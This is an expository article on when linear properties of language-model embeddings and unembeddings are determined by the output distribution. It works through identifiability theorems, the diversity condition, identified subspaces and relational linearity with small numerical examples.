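# Identifiability of linear properties in next-token language models

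## Background: linear structure, and models with identical outputs

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Current models are neural networks that turn the text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and compute the probabilities from them. Researchers keep finding simple geometry in these vectors. The step from one form of a word to another points in the same direction for many words, and a linear classifier can often read a fact about the text from the vector. The claim that networks represent features of their input as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

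Training optimizes a model's probabilities and doesn't directly constrain its vectors. Two models can produce identical probabilities from different vectors, so it is a little odd that the same geometry appears so often. Identifiability theory, a part of statistics, studies how much can be inferred about a model from the probability distribution it produces. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) uses this theory to work out which linear properties a language model's outputs determine.

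### The next-token predictor

Write x for the text so far and y for a candidate next token. The model has two parts. A function f turns the whole text into a vector f(x) of d numbers, the *embedding*. A function g gives each token in the vocabulary a vector g(y) of the same length, the *unembedding*. (Elsewhere "embedding" often means the vector that a network looks up for each input word. Here it means the last vector the network computes for the text.) To score a token, the model takes the dot product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one:

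p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all tokens y′ in the vocabulary. Since Z(x) does not depend on y, one can also write p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)). A model of this form is a *next-token predictor*.

When one divides the probability of one token by that of another, Z(x) cancels. Taking the logarithm leaves

log [ p(y₁ | x) / p(y₀ | x) ] = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

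The left side is the *log-odds* of y₁ against y₀ after the text x. It is a linear function of the embedding, and most of the theory depends on this. Only differences between unembeddings matter, so adding the same vector to every g(y) leaves all probabilities unchanged.

Decoder-only transformers, the architecture behind the GPT models, fit this form with one small adjustment. Such a network passes the text through a stack of layers and ends with a vector, the hidden state, at each position. To predict the next token it uses only the hidden state at the last position, h(x). An output matrix with one row w(y) per token multiplies that vector, and in some models a bias b(y) comes on top, so the score of token y is w(y)·h(x) + b(y). The bias disappears into the dot product if one puts a constant 1 in front of the hidden state and the bias in front of the matrix row:

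f(x) = (1, h(x)) and g(y) = (b(y), w(y)).

Marconato and colleagues do this for GPT-J, an openly available transformer with six billion parameters. They follow *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020), which had already placed GPT-2 and GPT-3 in the same family, along with many image classifiers and BERT, a model that fills in missing words.

The function f contains all the complicated parts of the network, including its attention layers. The analysis treats f and g as arbitrary functions, limited only by d, the number of coordinates. It therefore applies to a very wide range of architectures, but it describes only the last layer. Lee and colleagues warn against using theorems of this kind to justify claims about intermediate layers, where many of the reported linear features are found.

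### Three linear properties and their history

A *linear property* is a statement about directions, subspaces or linear maps inside one model. Marconato and colleagues open with an example in which the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". In terms of unembeddings, g("easiest") − g("easy") is a multiple of g("luckiest") − g("lucky"). By the log-odds formula, if the two differences are equal, any text that makes "easiest" twenty times as probable as "easy" must also make "luckiest" twenty times as probable as "lucky". If the differences are parallel but of unequal length, the two log-odds are proportional, with the same factor after every text. Either relation must hold even after texts about exams that never mention luck, so we should expect real models to satisfy it approximately at best.

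Another example is the language of a text. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a model's vectors. It has a weight vector w and a number b, and it labels a text x English when w·f(x) + b is positive and non-English otherwise. A flat boundary therefore separates the embeddings of texts labeled English from the rest. Marconato and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that sentence embeddings separate by language with good accuracy.

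Relations between things can be linear too. In "Jimi Hendrix plays the guitar", one can think of "plays" as a matrix that turns the vector for "Jimi Hendrix" into the vector for "the guitar". The same matrix should then turn the vectors for other musicians into the vectors for their instruments. Relational linearity adapts this idea to next-token predictors by comparing the embedding of a text with the embedding of the same text followed by a query.

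These ideas are older than current language models. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, treated concepts as points in space and held that A is to B as C is to D when the step from A to B equals the step from C to D, so the ideal answer to an analogy lies at C + B − A. They used a three-dimensional map of 30 mammals, which Nancy Henley had derived from people's ratings of dissimilarity, and gave 35 students problems such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" with four possible answers. The answer nearest the ideal point received 70.9% of first choices. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix, and learned both from examples. In one test, the concepts were the digits 0 to 9 and the relations were operations such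 as "+3", modulo 10. After training on 70 of the 90 possible facts, their system completed all 90 correctly. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, then found that analogies could be solved by adding and subtracting word vectors from a neural language model that had not been trained to do analogies. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to the vector for "queen", and the same arithmetic correctly answered almost 40% of 8,000 questions about word forms, where guessing would get a small fraction of one percent.

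In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues took their word vectors from the network's input layer, which maps each word to a vector, so they studied neither f nor g in the sense used here. Analogy scores also depend heavily on the questions. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly had 75% accuracy on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

### Different vectors, same probabilities

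Paccanaro and Hinton's digits show that a system can give the right answers with more than one internal arrangement. The solution they built by hand puts the ten digits in order around a circle, 36 degrees apart, so "+1" is a turn of 36 degrees. Their trained system also spread the digits evenly around a circle, but in a different order, so "+1" was a turn of about 108 degrees in the opposite direction and "+3" was the turn of 36 degrees. Each relation is a rotation in both solutions, and both give 7 for "4 + 3".

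The hand-built and trained solutions agree on the best answer but give different probabilities to the others. Paccanaro and Hinton made the probability of an answer fall with its distance from the predicted point, so after "4 + 3" the runners-up are 6 and 8 in the hand-built solution, and 0 and 4 in the trained one. The condition that matters for identifiability is much stronger than agreement on the best answer. Two next-token predictors are *distribution-equivalent* when they share a vocabulary and give every token the same probability after every text.

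Even this strict condition leaves the vectors free to vary. Take any invertible d × d matrix A and define a new model by

f′(x) = A⁻¹ f(x) and g′(y) = Aᵀ g(y).

Its scores are the old ones:

f′(x)·g′(y) = f(x)ᵀ (A⁻¹)ᵀ Aᵀ g(y) = f(x)·g(y).

For a two-dimensional example of this change, let f(x) = (2, 1), g("yes") = (1, 0) and g("no") = (0, 1), so that "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 1. Let A be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The new embedding is (1, 1), and the new unembeddings are (1, 1) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "no". The scores are still 2 and 1, but the angle between the two unembeddings has changed from 90 to 45 degrees. The two models have identical outputs, yet a researcher who attached meaning to the right angle in the first would not find it in the second.

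This swap preserves linear properties. Parallel differences between unembeddings remain parallel after multiplication by Aᵀ. A linear probe with weights w on the old embeddings gives the same outputs as one with weights Aᵀw on the new embeddings. If multiplication by a matrix B represents a relation between the old embeddings, multiplication by A⁻¹BA represents it between the new ones. Lengths and angles can change.

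Distribution-equivalent models can differ in ways other than the matrix swap, and these differences can affect which linear properties a model has. For example, we can append to every embedding an extra coordinate s(x), which holds any number computed from the text, and append a zero to every unembedding. The new coordinate adds zero to every dot product, so the probabilities don't change. If s(x) is 1 when the text has an even number of letters and 0 when it has an odd number, a linear probe can tell the two cases apart perfectly in the enlarged model, but there may well be no such probe for the original model.

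### Identifiability, and two questions

A statistical model is identifiable in the classical sense if two parameter settings θ and θ′ give the same distribution only when θ = θ′. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense. The simplest reason, which Roeder and colleagues mention, is that exchanging two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the parameters but not the function. The matrix swap also changes the functions f and g themselves.

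Theorists therefore specify a kind of difference they are willing to ignore, formally an equivalence relation ~, and call a model *identifiable up to* that difference if equal distributions always imply θ ~ θ′. Log-odds are identifiable exactly, because they are functions of the probabilities. The angle between two unembeddings is not identifiable, as the "yes" and "no" example showed. For the embeddings and unembeddings as a whole, Roeder and colleagues proved identifiability up to an invertible linear map, provided the vectors are varied enough to span the space. Marconato and colleagues removed that condition and described exactly how any two distribution-equivalent next-token predictors can differ, even when their vectors have different dimensions.

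Using this description, we can ask whether a linear property found in one model must hold in every distribution-equivalent model. The parity probe shows that this is not always the case. When a property must hold in all of them, a researcher who finds it in one model can count on it in every model with the same outputs. Otherwise, something other than the outputs, such as the architecture or the training procedure, must explain why a model has the property.

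The other question is whether a positive answer to the first would explain why researchers find linear properties in so many models. The argument would be that separately trained models learn from similar text and come to predict it in similar ways. If all models with a given next-token distribution share a property, then finding it in many models is not a coincidence.

Language models do not represent every feature linearly. Lee and colleagues list features that models represent in other shapes, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Separately trained models also do not produce exactly the same outputs. Marconato and colleagues observe that one could expect identical outputs if both models perfectly reproduced the distribution of their training text. They add that no model of this form can do so when some sequences never occur, because the exponential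 gives every token a probability above zero.

A further difficulty is that a theorem stating that either all equivalent models have a property or none do would still hold if none did. It implies that if one model has a linear property, its equivalents do too, but it doesn't explain why the first model has it. Marconato and colleagues accept this. They offer identifiability as a possible explanation of how widespread linear properties are, and leave why such properties emerge to future work.

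## Finding the part of a representation that the outputs determine

A linear property is certain to appear in every equivalent model only if it concerns something that the outputs determine. The probabilities stay the same if we apply the matrix swap, add a coordinate that is always multiplied by zero in the dot product, or add the same vector to every unembedding. A theorem by Marconato and colleagues implies that any change that preserves the probabilities is a combination of these. To find the part of the vectors that none of these changes affects, we work backwards from the probabilities.

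### The table of log-odds

We pick any token y₀ as a reference and define g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀). The log-odds of y against y₀ after the text x are then f(x)·g₀(y), with no normalizer.

The log-odds form a table with a row for every possible text and a column for every token except y₀. Each cell holds the log-odds of that token after that text. The table contains the same information as the output distribution, because we can recover the probabilities from a row by exponentiating its entries, appending a 1 for y₀ and dividing by the total. Two models are therefore distribution-equivalent exactly when their tables agree in every cell. The choice of reference token doesn't change the information in the table. Since g(y) − g(y₁) = g₀(y) − g₀(y₁), switching the reference to y₁ only subtracts the y₁ column from the others.

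The table is also a product of two matrices. The rows of the left matrix are the embeddings, and the columns of the right matrix are the vectors g₀(y). The rank of the table is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others as weighted sums. It can't exceed d, because the embeddings and the vectors g₀(y) all have d coordinates. Marconato and colleagues call the rank the *effective complexity* of the model, although they define it through subspaces, as explained below.

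Models with the same outputs have the same table, so effective complexity is a property of the distribution and does not depend on the length of a model's vectors. Suppose a model with 1,024 coordinates has the same outputs as one with 768. The rank of their common table is at most 768, so at least 256 dimensions of the larger model's space do not affect its predictions.

Finding every model with a given output distribution now amounts to finding every way to split a given table into two factors.

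### When the vectors span the whole space

The answer is simplest when the rank equals d. A set of vectors *spans* a space if their weighted sums reach every point in it. A model satisfies the *diversity condition* when both its embeddings f(x) and the differences g₀(y) span the whole d-dimensional space.

Take a model (f, g) that satisfies this condition, and another model (f′, g′) with the same outputs and the same d. Choose d tokens whose differences g₀(y) are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a d × d matrix T. Let T′ hold the differences for the same tokens in the other model. Because the tables agree, every text satisfies

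Tᵀ f(x) = T′ᵀ f′(x).

The matrix T is invertible, so

f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Tᵀ)⁻¹ T′ᵀ.

The same A works for every text. It must be invertible, because a matrix that flattened some dimension could not produce vectors f(x) that span the whole space. Substituting A f′(x) for f(x) in the log-odds gives g₀(y) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹ g₀′(y) for every token. Two models related in this way by an invertible matrix are *linearly equivalent*. They differ only by that matrix and possibly by a common shift of the unembeddings.

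For example, suppose d is 2 and there are three tokens. Suppose also that the differences g₀(y₁) and g₀(y₂) are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model, and (2, 0) and (1, 1) in the second. Then T is the identity matrix and A has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). If the log-odds after some text are 4 and 3, the embedding must be (4, 3) in the first model and (2, 1) in the second. Multiplying (2, 1) by A gives (4, 3), the first model's embedding.

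The embedding (4, 3) here is the pair of log-odds. More generally, in every model that satisfies the diversity condition, the embedding of a text is an invertible linear function of d of its log-odds, so the embedding is a list of d log-odds up to a linear change of coordinates.

Roeder and colleagues proved linear identifiability with essentially this argument, but under a stronger condition. They assumed that there are d pairs of tokens whose differences are linearly independent in both models. Marconato and colleagues need diversity in only one of the two. This is useful because a researcher who has checked a single model can apply the theorem to all models with the same outputs and the same d.

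Marconato and colleagues also relaxed the condition on embeddings. The older theorem, as they state it, requires the differences between embeddings to span the space, whereas their version requires only that the embeddings themselves span it. The change matters for transformers with an output bias. In the form described earlier, every embedding in such a model begins with a constant 1, so the difference between any two begins with 0 and the differences cannot span the space.

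In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) state a more recent version of the result that holds in both directions. If one model is diverse, another with the same d has the same outputs if and only if the two are linearly equivalent. They also show that A doesn't depend on the choice of reference token or of the d suitable tokens. The two networks can have different architectures and numbers of layers.

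The diversity condition requires at least d + 1 tokens, because fewer tokens cannot give d linearly independent differences. The "yes" and "no" example in the previous section failed because it had two coordinates and only two tokens. Language models usually have several times more tokens than coordinates. Roeder and colleagues call the condition mild because randomly drawn initial weights produce linearly dependent differences with probability zero. That argument seems weaker for trained weights, which are no longer a random draw, but one can check the condition directly by looking for d independent vectors among the unembedding differences and another d among the embeddings of a sample of texts. Directions in which the vectors vary only very slightly are hard to check, because they satisfy the condition mathematically but rounding errors can be larger than the variation.

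### A coordinate that the outputs ignore

Marconato and colleagues give a small example of what can happen without diversity. Their model has two coordinates and three tokens, with unembeddings

g(y₀) = (1, 0), g(y₁) = (1, 1), g(y₂) = (1, −1).

Three tokens would be enough for d = 2, but these three unembeddings lie on a vertical line, so the differences g₀(y₁) = (0, 1) and g₀(y₂) = (0, −1) span only the vertical axis. For an embedding (a, b), the three scores are a, a + b and a − b. Adding a to all three scores does not change the probabilities. The log-odds are b and −b.

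One can therefore change the first coordinate of every embedding at will. Marconato and colleagues add a rapidly oscillating cosine to it. Squaring it has the same effect and gives rounder numbers:

| Text | f(x) | f′(x) | Log-odds of y₁ and y₂ | Probabilities of y₀, y₁, y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| x₂ | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 1, −1 | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 |
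| x₃ | (3, 2) | (9, 2) | 2, −2 | 0.117, 0.867, 0.016 |

In the original model f, the steps from x₁ to x₂ and from x₂ to x₃ are both (1, 1). After squaring, they are (3, 1) and (5, 1), which are not parallel. A linear map sends equal steps to equal steps, so the two models are not linearly equivalent, although their predictions are identical. Finding equal steps in f is therefore no reason to expect them in f′.

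Every row of log-odds in this example is a multiple of (1, −1), so the table has rank 1 and a single coordinate is enough to produce it. A model that uses only the second coordinate of f(x) as its embedding, with unembeddings 0, 1 and −1 for the three tokens, makes the same predictions as the other two models. The older theorem doesn't apply to this comparison because it assumes that the models' embeddings have the same dimension.

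### The identified subspaces

In the example, the part of the embedding that does not affect the outputs is the first coordinate. In a real model, this part need not line up with any coordinate, and some parts of the unembeddings may also have no effect on the outputs. We therefore need a definition that works wherever these parts lie.

Let F be the space that the embeddings span, and G the space that the differences g₀(y) span. The orthogonal projector P_F is the matrix that replaces a vector by the nearest point in F, and P_G does the same for G. Projecting a vector onto a space that already contains it changes nothing, so f(x) = P_F f(x) and g₀(y) = P_G g₀(y). The log-odds are therefore

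f(x)·g₀(y) = f(x)ᵀ P_F P_G g₀(y).

Marconato and colleagues use the product in the middle, P_F P_G, to define two *identified subspaces*, M and N. M is the image of P_F P_G, which is the set of vectors one gets by projecting G onto F. The kernel of P_F P_G is the set of vectors that the product sends to zero. N is the orthogonal complement of this kernel, which is also the set of vectors one gets by projecting F onto G.

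To see that M is the right choice, split an embedding into its projection onto M and a remainder. The remainder lies in F and is orthogonal to the projection of every g₀(y) onto F. It follows that the remainder is orthogonal to every g₀(y) itself, so it adds nothing to any log-odds. The same reasoning works for the unembeddings and N. One can therefore drop both remainders:

f(x)·g₀(y) = (P_M f(x))·(P_N g₀(y)).

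M and N have the same dimension, and it equals the rank of the table of log-odds. This is the effective complexity. Marconato and colleagues also give a formula for it:

dim M = dim F − dim(F ∩ G^⊥),

where G^⊥ is the set of vectors orthogonal to everything in G. In words, one counts the dimensions that the embeddings use and subtracts those that no unembedding difference can detect.

The paper's example uses three dimensions, with perpendicular unit vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃. The embeddings span e₁ and e₂, while the unembedding differences span e₁ and e₃. The projectors are P_F = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ and P_G = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₃e₃ᵀ, and their product is e₁e₁ᵀ. (The published paper misprints P_G as e₂e₂ᵀ + e₃e₃ᵀ.) So M and N are both the line along e₁, and the effective complexity is 1. The embeddings' components along e₂ can take any values without changing the outputs, because every unembedding difference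 is zero along e₂. The same is true of the unembedding differences along e₃, where every embedding is zero.

M and N both equal the overlap of F and G only when the order of the two projections doesn't matter. The order does matter, for example, when all embeddings lie on the horizontal axis of a plane and all unembedding differences lie on the diagonal through (1, 1). F and G then meet only at zero, but the dot product (a, 0)·(b, b) = ab is generally not zero. Projecting the diagonal onto the horizontal axis gives the whole axis, so M is the horizontal axis. Projecting the other way gives the diagonal, so N is the diagonal, and the effective complexity is again 1.

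If a model satisfies the diversity condition, F, G, M and N are all the whole space. In the example with the free first coordinate, M and N are both the vertical axis. A parity coordinate added only to the embeddings lies outside M for the same reason.

### The general theorem

We can now compare any two models, whatever the lengths of their vectors. Let M′ and N′ be the identified subspaces of (f′, g′). The two models are *extended linearly equivalent* if M and M′ have the same dimension and there are matrices A and B such that

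P_M f(x) = A P_M′ f′(x) for every text x,

P_N g₀(y) = B P_N′ g₀′(y) for every token y.

Here A must be an invertible map from M′ onto M, and B an invertible map from N′ onto N. They must also satisfy AᵀB = P_M′ P_N′, which ensures that the dot products are the same. If both models satisfy the diversity condition, the right side of this equation is the identity matrix, so B equals (Aᵀ)⁻¹ and the relation reduces to ordinary linear equivalence.

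Marconato and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that two next-token predictors have the same output distribution if and only if they are extended linearly equivalent. The theorem does not require diversity or equal dimensions.

This holds because the two models are factorizations of the same table. Within one model, the row for a text is a linear function of P_M f(x). The only vector in M that is orthogonal to every g₀(y) is zero, so one can also compute P_M f(x) linearly from the row. The same is true of the other model, which has the same row, so one linear map takes P_M′ f′(x) to the row and another takes the row to P_M f(x). The same argument works for tokens, using the table's columns instead of its rows.

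The published proof builds the matrices explicitly, in five steps:

1. Set the log-probabilities of the two models equal and subtract those of y₀. The normalizers cancel and leave f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y).
2. Choose enough tokens for their differences to span G in one model and G′ in the other. This gives a set of linear equations between f(x) and f′(x). The matrix T may no longer be invertible, so use its pseudo-inverse, which reverses a matrix wherever the matrix has not destroyed information. The result is A, along with a matrix for the opposite direction.
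3. Compare ranks. A linear map can't create new dimensions, and there is now one in each direction, so M and M′ must have the same dimension. A must have that rank too.
4. Choose enough texts for their embeddings to span F and F′. Insert the relation between the embeddings into the log-odds and solve for the unembeddings, which gives B.
5. Compare ranks once more to show that B is invertible as a map from N′ onto N.

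Conversely, if A and B exist, substituting them into (P_M f(x))·(P_N g₀(y)) and using AᵀB = P_M′ P_N′ gives f′(x)·g₀′(y). The two models therefore have equal log-odds, and so equal probabilities.

In the three-token example, the embedding is a number b in the one-coordinate model and (a, b) in the two-coordinate model. Both A and B are the column (0, 1), which places b on the vertical axis. The theorem does not restrict the first coordinate, a.

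Anything added to the embeddings outside the identified subspaces must remain orthogonal to all the unembedding differences. In the three-dimensional illustration, the embeddings can vary freely along e₂ only as long as the unembedding differences have no component in that direction. If both had components along e₂, the product of those components would enter the log-odds and change the predictions.

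### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires both models to have the same vocabulary. Developers often split text into tokens differently, so it does not cover many of the comparisons one would like to make. Marconato and colleagues expect that a version restricted to the shared tokens holds under suitable conditions, but they have not proved it.

The outputs must also agree exactly after every text. Two models would meet this condition if they perfectly reproduced the distribution of their training text, but training can get stuck in a local optimum, and for some distributions there may be no finite d large enough. For real-valued inputs, Marconato and colleagues cite a proof that models of this form can approximate any conditional distribution arbitrarily closely if d is large enough, but the theorem requires equal outputs. Whether nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent vectors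 depends on how one measures the difference between outputs, as Nielsen and colleagues discuss.

The argument for diverse models works on one text at a time, so it still applies when two models agree on only some texts. Suppose two models agree exactly on all English texts, and one model's English embeddings span the whole space, as do its unembedding differences. Then f(x) = A f′(x) for every English text, but nothing follows about other texts.

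The theorem treats f and g as arbitrary functions, so any property that all equivalent models have also holds for all equivalent transformers. Proving that some equivalent model lacks the property is weaker evidence about transformers, because that model may be one that no real architecture or training procedure would produce.

Finally, no token may have probability zero, since the log-odds would then be infinite or undefined. The model's own probabilities always meet this condition, but some methods of generating text set the probabilities of all but the most probable tokens to zero, so the table of log-odds has to be computed from the probabilities before any such step.

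### Masked prediction

Roeder and colleagues' theorem also covers masked models such as BERT, which predict the hidden tokens in a partly hidden text x. If two such models are diverse and give the same probabilities for every x, an invertible matrix relates their vectors.

Next-token and masked models differ in how much we can infer about the model's distribution from a good training score. A next-token model assigns a probability to an entire text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens in order. Cai and Shi (2026) find in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* that a masked model with a nearly optimal loss may still have the wrong distribution over entire texts, even if all of its predictions come from one coherent distribution.

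Suppose a collection of text is half prose and half computer code, but a model's estimate of the share of prose is one third. With no context, the model gives prose a probability of 0.333 when the correct probability is 0.5. After enough of a text is visible, the correct odds might be a million to one in favor of prose. The model's odds are half as large, so it gives prose a probability of 0.999998 instead of 0.999999, which adds very little to the loss. Cai and Shi prove that if the visible part of the text always shows whether it is prose or code, the extra loss from such a mistake can shrink exponentially as the number of visible tokens grows, while the error in the proportions stays the same size.

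They also tested this with artificial sequences of 63 symbols. The true share of one kind of sequence was 0.5, and the model's estimate started at 0.4. With 31 symbols visible, their approximation predicted that gradient descent would need about 1.1 billion steps to halve the error, and no run did so within 100,000. When a tenth of the training examples left only one symbol visible, 776 steps were enough. These runs adjusted only the proportions and held everything else at its true value, so they isolate the effect but do not show how large it is in a full-sized model.

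Cai and Shi study the distribution, not the vectors that produce it, so their results don't contradict linear identifiability. The results do make its premise harder to establish for masked models, because two models with nearly optimal losses may still disagree when little of the text is visible. A small loss guarantees a nearly correct distribution for every possible kind of data only if training sometimes hides the whole text and scores the model on all the hidden tokens jointly. Scoring each hidden token separately is not enough, because when everything is hidden, it only tests the model's estimates of how common each token is at each position.

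## Stating a linear property in terms of outputs

The theorem on distribution-equivalent models relates one model's f and g to another's. It does not involve meanings, human labels or inner layers, so asking whether every equivalent model "represents gender as a direction" requires restating that phrase as a condition on embeddings and unembeddings. The answer can depend on the condition chosen. For example, the matrix swap preserves parallel vectors but not right angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) accordingly treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, which differ in their criteria for when two representations are the same.

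Marconato and colleagues restate several familiar properties using only f, g and the model's next-token probabilities. Some of these properties can also be written as equations between probabilities, without any vectors.

### Parallel differences between unembeddings

Two vectors u and v are parallel in a subspace Γ if P_Γ u = β P_Γ v for some nonzero number β, which may be negative. Here P_Γ is the projection onto Γ. If β could be zero, the zero vector would be parallel to every vector, but not every vector would be parallel to the zero vector.

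For unembeddings, the subspace that matters is N, the part of the unembedding space that affects the outputs. Lemma 8 of *All or None* concerns four tokens. The differences g(y₁) − g(y₀) and g(y₃) − g(y₂) are parallel in N if and only if there is a nonzero β such that, after every text s,

log [ p(y₁ | s) / p(y₀ | s) ] = β · log [ p(y₃ | s) / p(y₂ | s) ].

To see why, let u and v be the two differences. The log-odds are f(s)·u and f(s)·v, so the equation holds for every text exactly when f(s)·(u − βv) = 0 for every text, meaning that u − βv is orthogonal to every embedding. A vector in G, the span of the unembedding differences, is orthogonal to every embedding exactly when its projection onto N is zero. The equation therefore holds for every text exactly when P_N u = β P_N v.

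The restriction to N matters when some directions have no effect on the outputs. Suppose d is 3, the unembedding differences span all three dimensions, and the third coordinate of every embedding is zero. Then N is the plane of the first two coordinates. Let g("easiest") − g("easy") be (1, 2, 5) and g("luckiest") − g("lucky") be (2, 4, −1). These vectors are not parallel, but their projections onto N, (1, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 0), are. After a text with embedding (a, b, 0), the log-odds are a + 2b for the first pair of words and 2a + 4b for the second, so the second is always twice the first.

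One could therefore test for parallelism in N without access to any vectors. For each text in a large set, one would plot the log-odds of "easiest" against "easy" on one axis and those of "luckiest" against "lucky" on the other. If the differences are parallel in N, all points lie on a sloping line through the origin. A finite sample can refute the property but can't prove it, since the lemma requires the same β after every text.

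The lemma applies only to words that are single tokens. If the tokenizer splits "luckiest" into two tokens, the word has no unembedding of its own.

### Relational linearity

Many questions about a text do not concern its next word. To apply the theory to them, Marconato and colleagues split a sequence into a text s, a query q and a reply y. The text might be "All roads lead to Rome", the query "What is the written language?" and the reply "English". The same split works for facts about things, as in "Rome", "is the capital of" and "Italy". The text and the query can have any length, but the reply is one token.

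Write sq for the text followed by the query. Normally, the network computes f(sq) by running the whole sequence through all its layers. *Relational linearity* means that there is a shortcut from f(s), the embedding of the text alone. The researcher chooses a subspace Γ of G that contains the differences between the replies of interest, such as g("English") − g("Italian"). The model *linearly represents* q on Γ if there are a matrix A_q and a vector a_q such that, for every text s,

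P_Γ f(sq) = P_Γ (A_q f(s) + a_q).

A map like this, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, is called affine. A_q and a_q may depend on the query but not on the text. The projection limits the condition to the chosen replies. Without it, the condition would cover every token that could follow the query, including tokens unrelated to the query.

A_q produces another embedding, from which the model still has to score the replies, whereas Paccanaro and Hinton's matrices produce the vector for the answer directly.

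As a two-dimensional example, let the query ask whether a text is in English or Italian, and let g("English") − g("Italian") be (1, 0), so that Γ is the horizontal axis. If the first coordinate of f(sq) is always 2f₁(s) − f₂(s) + 0.5, where f₁ and f₂ are the two coordinates of f(s), then the model linearly represents the query on Γ. The second coordinate of f(sq) can depend on s in any way, because it does not affect the choice between the two replies.

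The answer depends on f(s) only through its component along (2, −1). In general, the directions of f(s) that matter for a query q form the subspace Γ_q, which contains the vectors A_qᵀγ for all γ in Γ. This subspace appears in each result below.

When the model satisfies the diversity condition, one can remove the vectors from the definition. In such a model, f(s) is a linear function of d of the log-odds after s. For any two replies y₁ and y₀ whose difference lies in Γ, relational linearity therefore says that

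log [ p(y₁ | sq) / p(y₀ | sq) ] = b + c₁ℓ₁(s) + … + c_dℓ_d(s),

where ℓ₁(s), …, ℓ_d(s) are the log-odds of d fixed tokens against a reference token after s alone. The numbers b and c₁, …, c_d are the same for every text. Since the equation contains only probabilities, it holds either for all models with a given output distribution or for none of them, which is the idea behind the theorem on shared properties.

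The equation also shows how demanding relational linearity is. For the text "Jimi Hendrix" and the query "plays the", the log-odds of "guitar" against "piano" after the full phrase must be a weighted sum, plus a constant, of the log-odds of tokens that might come straight after the name. Those tokens are mostly words like "was" and "and", so their exact probabilities, or those of much rarer tokens, must carry information about the musician's instrument. The same weights must work for every other musician, for texts that are not names, and for a text that ends with an instruction to ignore the next question. At best, we should expect a real model to satisfy this approximately, and only for some collection of texts.

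### Linear subspaces

Researchers often identify a subspace with a concept because many differences between token vectors lie in it. The relational version concerns whether such a subspace also encodes the answer to a query. For example, the difference g("Rome") − g("Roma") might indicate whether a text is in English or Italian.

A model *linearly represents a subspace* relative to a query q if, for every two tokens yᵢ and yⱼ whose difference g(yⱼ) − g(yᵢ) lies in the subspace, there is a vector γ in G such that, for every text s,

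(g(yⱼ) − g(yᵢ))·f(s) = γ·(f(sq) − a_q).

The left side is the log-odds of two tokens after the text alone. The right side measures the embedding after the query along some direction γ, with the constant a_q subtracted.

Proposition 11 derives this property from relational linearity. If the model linearly represents q on Γ, and Γ_q lies inside G, then the model linearly represents the subspace Γ_q relative to q. This holds because any difference in Γ_q equals A_qᵀγ for some γ in Γ, so its dot product with f(s) is γ·A_q f(s). By relational linearity, this equals γ·(f(sq) − a_q). The condition on Γ_q is necessary because the definition covers only subspaces of G. Diverse models always satisfy it because their G is the whole space.

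Suppose that g("Rome") − g("Roma") is (2, −1) in the two-dimensional example. It then lies in Γ_q, and the log-odds of "Rome" against "Roma" after the text determine the answer to the query:

| f(s) | Log-odds of "Rome" against "Roma" after s | Log-odds of "English" against "Italian" after sq | Probability of "English", if the reply is one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 5 | 5.5 | 0.996 |
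| (1, 2) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| (0, 2) | −2 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The definition restricts only pairs of tokens whose difference lies exactly in the subspace. A line in a space with thousands of dimensions may contain no such difference, in which case the condition holds trivially.

### Relational linear probing

An ordinary linear probe predicts a label that people have assigned to the text. A relational probe predicts the model's own reply to a query. Choose a set of possible replies y₁, …, y_ℓ and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. The model *can be linearly probed* for q on these replies if each has a weight vector wᵢ and a number bᵢ such that, for every text s, the rescaled probability of yᵢ after sq is

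exp(wᵢ·f(s) + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·f(s) + bⱼ).

The probe sees only the embedding of the text, without the query, and must reproduce the probabilities exactly.

By Proposition 13, relational linearity on Γ implies this property if Γ contains the differences between all the chosen replies. The proof gives the probe, with wᵢ = A_qᵀg(yᵢ) and bᵢ = a_q·g(yᵢ). In the example, the weights for "English" minus those for "Italian" are (2, −1), and the b values differ by 0.5. These differences give the last column of the table.

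With only two replies, the converse also holds. If a probe gives the right log-odds for "yes" against "no" after every text, and the two tokens have different unembeddings, we can build a suitable A_q and a_q from the probe's weights. For a yes-or-no query, relational probing is therefore equivalent to relational linearity on the line through g("yes") − g("no").

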